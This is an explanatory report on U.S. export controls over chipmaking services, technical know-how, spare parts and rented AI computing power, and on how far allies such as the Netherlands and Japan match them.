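# Export controls on services and know-how for AI and chips, and how far U.S. allies can match them

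## What an export control on know-how covers

An export control is a rule that requires a person or company to get a government's permission before sending certain things abroad. States apply these rules to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues mostly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors, the machines that make them and the artificial intelligence (AI) that runs on them.

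Export controls developed around goods, which officials can inspect at the border. But chip plants and AI developers get much of what they need from abroad without a shipment, including repairs, files of machine settings, training courses, and time on someone else's computers. Passing on know-how or capability this way is called intangible transfer.

U.S. rules now cover many of these flows. The rules of the allies that supply much of the machinery cover fewer, and how far those allies should follow the U.S. is disputed. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told journalists in Beijing on 25 November 2026 that his government was working to keep the MATCH Act from passing. The U.S. bill would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools in China.

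### Licences and what triggers them

To get a licence, an exporter tells the agency what the item is, who will receive it and for what purpose. The agency can approve the application, refuse it or approve it with conditions. A licence requirement is therefore not in itself a ban, and its strictness depends on how the agency reviews applications. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the U.S. requirement for AI chips going to China as a ban in practice, because BIS generally reviews applications under a "presumption of denial". Japan began requiring licences for chipmaking tools in 2023 without that presumption, according to press reports that CSIS cites. Policy can also change quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that BIS began requiring a licence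 for Nvidia's H20 chip in spring 2025 and approved its sale to China that August, on terms that gave the U.S. government 15% of the proceeds.

CSIS sorts the controls that matter for chips and AI into four kinds, according to what sets off the licence requirement.

List-based controls apply to the item itself. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a code and a technical description. An exporter whose product fits the description may need a licence, depending on the destination. This precision makes a list easy to apply but also easy to design around. When the October 2022 thresholds covered Nvidia's best AI chips, the company slowed the link between chips (from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second on one model) and offered the slower versions in China. BIS judged these versions nearly comparable for training AI models and extended the controls to them a year later.

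End-user controls depend on who receives an item. BIS publishes an Entity List of companies, institutes and people to whom exporters may not send specified items without a licence. It includes Huawei, the memory-chip maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. Listing a company is a weak way to control know-how, though, because staff can take what they know to an unlisted one. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government and, the Congressional Research Service notes, reportedly transferred research teams and design capabilities with it. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed licensing technology from U.S. and other foreign firms.

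End-use controls restrict exports based on how they will be used, so they can cover an item that no list mentions. For decades they mainly targeted weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS added the production of advanced chips in China. It defined these as processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more, and it has since revised the definition twice. Such a control depends heavily on what the exporter knows. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS's "knowledge" standard limits a firm's responsibility for how its customer uses the goods.

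Service controls restrict activities, even when every part, program and document involved can be exported without restriction. The U.S. version applies to "U.S. persons", including both companies and individuals. BIS traditionally limited this control to work on weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022, BIS declared that helping an advanced Chinese chip plant could count as support for such weapons, a judgment that CSIS calls novel.

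An export control applies only where the government that imposed it has jurisdiction. In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and related chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which involved no export from Japan. The United States addresses this kind of gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends U.S. controls to some foreign-made items produced with U.S. technology or software, or with equipment derived from it. CSIS found no ally with a meaningful equivalent.

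### Flows that no customs officer sees

A chip plant keeps buying from its toolmakers long after the machines arrive, because machines wear and drift out of alignment and their makers keep updating the software. Chipmakers rely on maintenance and support from ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Zhang explains that this support limits stoppages and improves the performance of machines already in use, so a control on new sales alone would let installed machines keep getting better. ASML also has a large financial stake. It expects about 20% of its net sales to come from China in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site, puts the sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion.

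Know-how also includes recipes. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and for each one engineers must set the gas mixture, temperature, exposure and timing. They find good values through long trial and error, and the resulting file is small enough to e-mail. Engineers who change employers and trainees who go home remember a fair part of it. As of September 2025, the Congressional Research Service still counted training for Chinese staff among the parts of the semiconductor supply chain open to China, along with computing power bought from third parties.

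Know-how also flows out of China. A Chinese design firm without its own plant can send its design files to a contract manufacturer abroad and get finished chips back. In 2023 BIS extended its controls to Chinese designers that use U.S. design software, which some observers saw as an attempt to curtail this practice.

AI adds two flows, remote access to chips and the transfer of trained models. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, but the developer does not have to own them. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting it, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that, together with the input, determine its output.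 The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on a suitable machine without having paid for the training.

### An engineer's visit and a rented data centre

When a machine stops in an advanced chip plant in China, the toolmaker may send an engineer to replace a worn part, install a software update and train the plant's staff to keep the machine within tolerance. Customs officers would see the part at most. Whether anyone needs a licence, and for which of these acts, can depend on the toolmaker's country, the engineer's nationality, the origin of the part and the kind of chips the plant makes.

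Suppose a Chinese company wants to train an AI model on chips that U.S. rules keep it from buying. A data-centre operator in Malaysia has lawfully imported such chips and rents them out. The company logs in from Shanghai, uploads its data, trains the model and downloads the weights, while the chips stay in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the newest U.S. rule, links such rentals to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, though it acknowledges that some of the hardware probably also went on to China.

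### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Most U.S. allies built their export controls on lists that they draw up together. For conventional arms and dual-use items, they do this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which governments agreed to set up in 1995. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War body through which the Western allies coordinated controls on the Eastern bloc. Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* lists 42 participating states, including the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Russia, but not China or Taiwan.

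Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement promise to control everything on its common lists, but each does so through its own law and decides each licence for itself. The founding text, reprinted in the arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), leaves members free to grant a licence that another has refused. A state that approves an essentially identical deal within three years of another's refusal must notify the other members within 60 days, but only if the deal involves the more sensitive items. The text also provides that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so it cannot produce a control aimed at China by name.

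The Wassenaar Arrangement is slow to adopt new controls because its members decide by consensus and their plenary normally meets once a year. CSIS estimates that adding an item to the control lists can take up to three years even in favourable conditions, and it considers agreement on anything geopolitical unfeasible while Russia is a member. Some like-minded members have begun to harmonise controls informally without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

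The lists still matter because other laws copy them. The European Union's dual-use regulation adopts and expands the Wassenaar standards and makes them directly applicable in every member state (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026). Anything the lists leave out therefore tends to be missing from national law too, unless a government adds it.

The dual-use list covers goods, software and technology in nine categories, from special materials to aerospace, but it has no category for services, which is a large omission. It still covers some assistance as "technology", which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) define as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. The definition includes technical assistance in the form of instruction, skills, training, working knowledge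 or consulting. It excludes information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

The definition treats the parts of the engineer's visit differently. The replacement part may be a listed good, and the update may be listed software. The training may be technology if the machine is of a listed type and the lessons convey more than the public manuals do. Fitting the part is only labour, which the lists do not cover. They also do not cover the Malaysian rental, as long as the operator provides its customer with only the use of the chips. Wassenaar does have a provision for unlisted items headed for military use in a country under an arms embargo, and CSIS mentions service controls in the international regimes in connection with weapons of mass destruction, but these do not amount to a general control on services.

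European lawyers use "technical assistance" more broadly, to mean services linked to controlled items, including repair and maintenance. The EU regulation names it separately from technology. The broader and narrower senses are easy to confuse.

### U.S. steps from October 2022 to November 2026

The United States went ahead of the common lists, at first alone and then through a reported deal with the Netherlands and Japan. BIS has described the purpose as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The main steps, which follow the Congressional Research Service's chronology as far as September 2025, are these:

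- 7 October 2022: BIS put advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and U.S. persons' help to advanced Chinese plants under licence.
- 17 October 2023: BIS caught the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China and extended some controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.
- 2 December 2024: BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
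- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.
- 16 January 2025: BIS set out checks for chip foundries and packaging firms in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- 13 May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
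- September 2025: BIS withdrew, with effect from the end of the year, the standing authorisations that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring U.S. tools into their Chinese plants without individual licences.
- April 2026: a bipartisan group of senators introduced the MATCH Act, which was still a bill in late November.
- 19 November 2026: the Remote Access Rule took effect, with licence requirements for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies; it also, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights.

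## How U.S. law reaches engineers, technical information and repair work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain no single rule on services. When a toolmaker sends an engineer to a Chinese chip plant, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for the parts and software she brings, for the information she passes on and, if she or her employer is American, for the work itself. In each case the first issue is jurisdiction. BIS describes everything it regulates as "subject to the EAR", and its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes this from the need for a licence. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, because the licence requirement comes from another part of the rules.

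U.S. jurisdiction covers every item in the United States, every U.S.-origin item "wherever located" and some foreign-made items with U.S. inputs. Items include software and technology as well as goods. A repair manual written in California therefore stays subject to the EAR when a Dutch firm e-mails it from Eindhoven to Shanghai.

### Passing on technical information

BIS defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which includes e-mailing a file abroad. It also counts "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a toolmaker in Arizona shows controlled drawings to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, it has exported them to China. If the engineer had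 already become a Canadian citizen, the export would be to Canada.

Technology can be released to a foreign person through "oral or written exchanges" or through inspection that reveals the technology. A close look at an open machine may therefore count as a release, while a tour past closed ones does not. The deemed-export rule does not cover permanent U.S. residents or people with protected status, such as refugees. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, research institutions and biochemical firms among typical licence holders.

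The same logic applies abroad, so if a Dutch company shares controlled U.S. technology with a Chinese employee in the Netherlands, BIS treats this as a re-export to China, subject to some exemptions. One exemption covers permanent employees whose company screens them for "substantive contacts" with embargoed countries. These contacts include regularly traveling to such a country, having business relationships there and receiving a salary from there. BIS presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk of diversion.

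An engineer's own knowledge is harder to regulate. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the definition of release included the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, and release now covers only inspection and exchanges. An American-trained engineer who tunes a machine in Shanghai without explaining how she does it therefore releases no technology, but she may well release some if she talks the plant's staff through each step. The information rules cover teaching but not skilled labour, which is one reason BIS also regulates what U.S. persons do.

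### Published information, encrypted files and "use" technology

Like the Wassenaar lists, the EAR leave out public information and basic research. Information counts as published if anyone may obtain it, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website, and pass it on without restriction. Results of fundamental research qualify if the researchers intend to publish them, but lose the exception if a company decides to keep them proprietary. BIS also excludes patents and the content of university catalogue courses. These exceptions help academics much more than chip plants, because toolmakers and chipmakers keep service manuals and process recipes secret.

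Encryption creates a narrower exception. BIS does not treat sending, taking or storing a file as an export if it meets four conditions:

- the information is unclassified;
- the encryption is end-to-end, so that nobody between the sender and the recipient can read the file;
- the cryptography meets a U.S. federal standard or is equally effective;
- nobody intentionally stores the file in a country of Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a U.S. arms embargo, which includes China.

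Data that only pass through a Chinese network do not count as stored there. A U.S. toolmaker can thus keep encrypted manuals on a server in Ireland without a licence, even if the operator employs Chinese technicians, as long as the operator does not have the decryption key. But the exception does not let the toolmaker deliver the manuals to a Chinese customer. If it sends the customer a password, knowing that this will release controlled technology, it needs the same authorisation as it would to send the technology itself.

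The definition of "use" leaves more room for repair work. Some entries on the Commerce Control List control technology for the "use" of a machine, which part 772 of the EAR defines as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Because the definition joins these activities with "and", BIS has required information to cover all six to count as "use" technology. An entry that controls only "use" technology therefore does not cover a manual that explains installation and repair but not overhaul. If the manual comes from the United States, it is still subject to the EAR, but as an unlisted item that usually needs no licence.

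This opening is mostly closed at advanced Chinese plants. The October 2022 end-use control does not depend on a list, so even a partial repair manual needs a licence if the sender knows it will help make advanced chips there. The six-part test matters more at older plants and for foreign engineers inside the United States, where often only a list entry can trigger a licence requirement.

### The U.S.-person control

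Section 744.6 of the EAR regulates people and companies directly. *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*, a compliance commentary, summarises who counts as a U.S. person: citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals, and companies incorporated or registered in the United States, including their overseas branches. Part 772 adds anyone in the country. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is a separate company outside this definition, although U.S. controls may still apply to the items it handles.

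*Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* (2011), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, dealt only with weapons proliferation at the time. It barred U.S. persons from exporting an item without a licence if they knew it would go into nuclear explosive devices or missiles in certain countries. In March 2021, BIS spelled out which kinds of support the section covered and widened it further, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons*.

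The current version of the basic prohibition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, covers nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, whole plants for making certain chemical-weapon precursors, and military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Without a licence, a U.S. person may not "support" any of these. Support includes shipping foreign goods from one foreign country to another, arranging for someone else to do so, and "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a covered end use. The prohibition therefore applies to labour even when no part, file or lesson is transferred. The section also covers repair, maintenance, installation, overhaul and refurbishing. Because it joins them with "or", any one of them is enough, whereas "use" technology must cover all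 of them.

Advanced chip plants do not appear among these end uses, and BIS used a different power to extend the control to them in October 2022. The section allows BIS to "inform" U.S. persons that a licence is required because an activity could involve prohibited support. BIS can do so in a letter to one company, but it can also do so in a notice to everyone. The October 2022 notice, since amended, declares that certain work for chip plants "could involve 'support' for the weapons of mass destruction-related end uses". It requires U.S. persons to get a licence for supplying or servicing items that are *not* subject to the EAR, in these cases:

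- any item that the person knows a Chinese-owned plant will use to develop or make chips, if the plant makes advanced chips;
- listed types of chipmaking tools, materials, software and technology for a Chinese-owned plant, if the person does not know whether it makes advanced chips;
- the most advanced chipmaking tools, and software and technology for them, going to China for any purpose.

The control is limited to items outside the EAR because BIS already had item and end-use controls for U.S.-origin goods and information. It lacked a way to stop an American from selling, installing or repairing a foreign machine. "Chinese-owned" here also covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any other Country Group D:5 country. It does not cover a plant in China that belongs to a South Korean or Taiwanese company, so this part of the rules leaves U.S. persons free to service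 machines there.

BIS has since narrowed the control. The first version applied to U.S. citizens regardless of employer, and many stopped working at Chinese plants. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law summary of the October 2023 rules, describes BIS's aim as keeping U.S. companies from supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking while "avoiding unintended impacts". The revised section excludes U.S. individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in a Country Group A:5 or A:6 country. These groups include the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The exclusion does not apply if a Chinese company owns most of the employer.

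The exclusion covers only individuals. A U.S. company that services a foreign machine at an advanced Chinese plant still needs a licence, even though its American engineer does not. The same goes for the U.S. subsidiary of a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker, since a company incorporated in the United States is a U.S. person whoever owns it. For individuals, the control now mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese companies or for companies in countries outside the two groups. The exclusion depends on who the individual is working for on each job, so a freelancer can repair a machine for a Dutch toolmaker without a licence but needs one to do the same repair for a Chinese service firm.

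Smaller exclusions from the control cover clerical tasks, such as arranging a shipment that someone else has approved, and assembly, testing and packaging that do not change a chip's technology level. U.S. persons may also service the most advanced tools at plants that do not make advanced chips, although selling such tools to those plants still requires a licence. The exclusion for employees of allied companies does not lift the older prohibitions, so an American at a Dutch toolmaker still may not knowingly assist Chinese military intelligence.

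A U.S. person who does need a licence for a Chinese-owned plant generally faces a presumption of denial. But BIS reviews an application case by case if an item without this licence requirement performs the same function. This gives it some room to approve work that would otherwise go to a competitor.

### What the statute allows

Whether BIS had the power to extend the control to chip plants depends on ECRA. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites section 1753, which authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of items subject to U.S. jurisdiction. It also cites section 1754, which lets BIS list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and take "any other action necessary to carry out ECRA" that no other law prohibits.

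ECRA is more specific about people's activities. Section 1753 provides for controls on the activities of U.S. persons, wherever they are, relating to "specific" nuclear explosive devices, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. The rest of the list covers whole plants for chemical-weapon precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security and intelligence services. The list does not mention semiconductors, and BIS does not add them where its scope rules describe which activities are subject to the EAR. That description mentions weapons proliferation and military intelligence, and refers to section 744.6 for the details.

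The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore has to connect the chip plant to the weapons, and the connection is plausible. Designers of nuclear weapons and missiles rely on simulation, which requires powerful computers built with advanced chips. BIS still uses this kind of reasoning. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists "more effective weapons of mass destruction" among the dangers of advanced AI. A plant that makes advanced processors could well supply a weapons laboratory, and BIS has to find only that an engineer's work there "could involve" support for weapons.

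But this reasoning lowers the knowledge required for a violation. Under the basic prohibition, an engineer breaks the rule only if she knows that her work may assist a weapons programme or another covered end use. Under the 2022 notice, she needs to know only that the plant makes advanced chips, most of which go into phones, servers and other civilian products. The word "specific" in the statute suggests that Congress meant identifiable weapons projects, and a general-purpose memory plant fits that description poorly.

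The exclusion for employees of allied companies weakens the weapons argument. If repairing a lithography machine at a Chinese plant supports nuclear weapons, it does so whether a Dutch or a Chinese company pays the engineer. BIS could reply that it may enforce a broad power selectively, and that an allied government can supervise its own companies. That is reasonable as policy, but it has more to do with competition in chipmaking than with weapons. The existing list strongly supports controlling work for plants with known military customers. For other advanced plants, the legal basis is BIS's inference, perhaps helped by the power to take "necessary" action. That general power is weak support on its own, because Congress would have had little reason to list six kinds of activity if BIS could add others as it saw fit.

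Courts have had few chances to settle the point. ECRA exempts BIS's export-control rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment requirements and its ordinary route to judicial review. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers, but a toolmaker that depends on BIS for licences has little reason to sue. The weakness matters more for future controls, since any wider control on services would need either the same inference or a new statute.

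### Machines already in China

General Prohibition Ten, in part 736 of the EAR, bars anyone who knows that an item was exported in violation of the rules from selling, moving, storing, using, financing or servicing it without BIS's permission. The prohibition applies to foreigners as well as Americans. A Dutch technician who repairs a U.S.-made etching machine in China, knowing that a middleman obtained it with a false end-use statement, violates U.S. law even if he uses only Dutch parts and his own skill.

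General Prohibition Ten is the EAR's broadest ban on servicing, but it applies only to items subject to the EAR, and only when a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Chinese plants bought many of their U.S. machines lawfully before October 2022, and the prohibition does not stop anyone from repairing those machines. It also does not cover a Dutch machine that was never subject to the EAR.

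BIS can still restrict the upkeep of lawful machines by controlling the items they need. A machine may depend on software that stops working unless the supplier renews a licence key. Since December 2024, BIS has treated such a key like the software or hardware it unlocks. Even if the original sale needed no BIS licence, the supplier needs one for the next renewal if BIS has since imposed a requirement, for instance by putting the customer on the Entity List. The rule does not cover keys that switch on dormant functions, although a new function may change how BIS classifies the machine.

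### Spare parts

A U.S.-made spare part is subject to the EAR wherever it is. A Dutch toolmaker that ships a U.S.-made pump from its own warehouse to an advanced Chinese plant needs a licence, just as the U.S. manufacturer would, regardless of where the machine the pump is for was made.

BIS uses two tests for parts made abroad. One is the de minimis rule, which makes an item subject to the EAR if controlled U.S. content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25% for China. If a Dutch replacement module sells for €400,000 and contains €80,000 of controlled U.S. components, the share is 20% and the module is not subject to the EAR on this ground. With €120,000 of those components, the share is 30% and it is.

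Only controlled content counts, meaning components that would need a licence, because of what they are, if shipped to China on their own. BIS tells exporters to leave its end-use and end-user controls out of this calculation. Ordinary U.S. screws, cables and valves can therefore make up most of a module's value without bringing it under the EAR. If the toolmaker ships the same valves separately as spares, they are subject to the EAR as U.S.-origin items and may need a licence.

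BIS has removed the threshold for some chipmaking equipment. A foreign-made machine of the most advanced types can fall under the EAR if it contains even one controlled U.S. chip and is going to China, though BIS exempts machines from some allied countries.

The foreign direct product rule depends on how an item was made, so it can apply even if the item has no U.S. content. If the link to the United States is equipment in the plant, that equipment must be essential to production, which can include testing equipment. Each of the rule's several versions combines a condition on how the item was made with limits on the product, the destination or the customer. The version for chipmaking tools covers listed machines bound for China if they contain a component, such as a chip, that came from a plant with U.S.-derived equipment. Since the chip industry relies heavily on U.S. tools and software,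 nearly all modern machines would meet this condition.

The foreign direct product rule often doesn't cover spare parts, because its version for chipmaking tools applies only to products that fit particular list entries. A complete etching machine may fit, while a foreign-made seal or cooling unit for it does not. Another version covers a wider list of tools, but only for specially marked companies on the Entity List and for Chinese plants that make advanced processors or DRAM. The versions for Huawei and some other marked companies are not limited to tools. They can cover any foreign-made item that meets the rule's condition on how it was made, including a replacement circuit board, if the supplier knows that the company is a party to the transaction.

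In September 2025, BIS published a rule that would apply the Entity List's restrictions, including these versions of the foreign direct product rule, to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted, separately incorporated subsidiary can still buy some foreign-made parts that its listed parent cannot.

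The foreign direct product rule can also cover information. One version applies to technology that a Chinese-owned company develops for making a chip, if the company used certain U.S. design software. BIS can therefore control a design file that a Chinese engineer wrote in Shanghai.

### Three engineers at the same plant

The table below shows how these rules apply to a repair visit to a Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips. It assumes the machine reached China lawfully, the plant is not on the Entity List and none of the information is public. The company is normally responsible for obtaining any licence needed for a part, an update or a lesson, even when its engineer delivers these in person.

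| Act | U.S. citizen working for a U.S. toolmaker | U.S. citizen working for a Dutch toolmaker | Dutch citizen working for a Dutch toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing by hand, without new parts or lessons | No licence for her; the company needs one if the machine is not subject to the EAR | No licence | No licence |
| Supplying a U.S.-made part or software update | Licence | Licence | Licence |
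| Supplying a Dutch-made part | Licence | Licence only if the part is subject to the EAR | Licence only if the part is subject to the EAR |
| Training staff with U.S. information | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Training staff with Dutch information | Licence | No licence | No licence |

The U.S. toolmaker needs a licence for almost everything. If a part or file is subject to the EAR, the end-use control applies. If it is not, the U.S.-person control applies, because the company is a U.S. person supplying a foreign item to an advanced plant. Read literally, the U.S.-person control on servicing covers only machines outside the EAR, so it does not cover labour alone on the company's own U.S.-made machine. This gap has little practical value, because an engineer can seldom keep a complex machine running for long without supplying new parts or software, or explaining something to the plant's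 staff.

Since the 2023 revision, the American and the Dutch engineer at the Dutch toolmaker have been in the same position. Their treatment now depends on where the part and the information come from, which can be hard to establish. If the American learned a procedure at a previous U.S. employer and teaches it to the plant's staff, the information may still be of U.S. origin. If Dutch engineers have mixed controlled U.S. technology into their own manuals, the 25% threshold applies to the mixture, and the company must send BIS a one-time report on its calculation before relying on that threshold.

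If the engineers go to work for the Chinese plant itself, their nationality can determine whether they need a U.S. licence. The American needs one even to repair a Dutch machine herself, and BIS will presumptively refuse it. Her Dutch colleague can take the same job without one, as long as he brings no controlled U.S. technology with him. Location can also matter, because a Dutch engineer who logs in to the machine from an office in Arizona is a U.S. person while he is there. If he works for a Dutch company, though, he is covered by the same exclusion as an American.

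The Dutch toolmaker can therefore send either engineer with Dutch parts and Dutch information without a U.S. licence, if the parts pass both the de minimis and the foreign direct product tests. It may still need a Dutch licence, since complying with the EAR does not exempt anyone from another country's laws.

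## How U.S. law reaches rented computing power and AI models

An engineer who visits a Chinese chip plant usually brings something the EAR cover, but a company that rents computing power receives only the results of its computations. For years BIS told cloud companies that its rules did not cover such rentals. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for large rentals to Chinese companies by regulating how the owners of U.S. chips use them after export.

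### The cloud computing opinions

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on a provider's machines. BIS replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts of one inquiry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). It concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". According to DeButts (2014), the service stays outside the rules only if the provider does not export controlled software or technology. A provider could therefore need a licence if customers had to install a controlled program.

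In 2014, in response to a question about online shops whose customers use an application in the cloud without downloading it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated its earlier view. Under that view, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), foreign customers could run dual-use software on a U.S. server without an export taking place, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

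When BIS began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in October 2022, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still use them in someone else's data centre. Because the U.S.-person control covers services, an American provider had to turn away a customer it knew was working on missiles, but it did not have to turn away an ordinary Chinese technology company.

### From October 2023 to the AI Diffusion Rule

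The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), extended the chip controls to Chinese companies outside China. Section 744.23 of the EAR now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they are "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This covers, for example, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that orders chips for itself. The rule did not expressly address companies that only rent time on chips, and companies acted as if renting were allowed.

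In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed, under emergency economic powers rather than ECRA, that U.S. cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have given the government information about rentals without requiring a licence for them.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the supply of chips to most of the world, and so the computing power available for rent. Its worldwide licensing scheme sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the first, according to Mondaq's legal summary *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In other countries, BIS capped the number of chips that specially authorised data-centre operators could receive. The rule let small buyers import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White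 House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Suppliers using this allowance had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to a Hogan Lovells summary on JD Supra.

None of this took practical effect, because BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

In guidance issued at the same time, BIS warned that supplying chips or services to a cloud provider that trains AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country raises a "red flag", a sign that the chips may serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also said that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training models that might support such uses. According to National Law Review, the guidance also encouraged exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely.

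The May 2025 guidance relied on existing end-use controls, so it added a warning but no new licence requirement. For example, a Malaysian operator training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer had reason to check for a military connection, but could go ahead if it found none.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first required checks on remote users for chips that it allowed into China itself. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased licence review for some less powerful chips and required the Chinese recipients to screen who would use them over a network.

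### What section 744.24 requires

The Remote Access Rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a licence if they know the items will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same applies to software and technology for the chips. "Chinese" again includes companies from Macau and every Country Group D:5 country, such as Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

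The data centre can be in any country outside the United States. BIS did not exempt allies, although it did in the U.S.-person control. A data centre in Rotterdam that rents enough U.S. chips to a Chinese company is in the same position as one in Johor. WilmerHale notes that U.S. companies' data centres abroad are not exempt either.

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between such sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule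 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

The count also includes access through an intermediary. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that the control applies if a non-Chinese customer of the data centre trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or provides models to one. If a Singapore start-up rents 900 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the data centre's operator is therefore subject to the licence requirement.

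Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge, and the seller must clear up the doubt before going ahead. A seller therefore cannot protect itself by not asking. The ownership question is also broader than the licence test, which depends on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. Holland & Knight read this as a sign that BIS will consider control as well as share ownership when identifying a company's ultimate parent.

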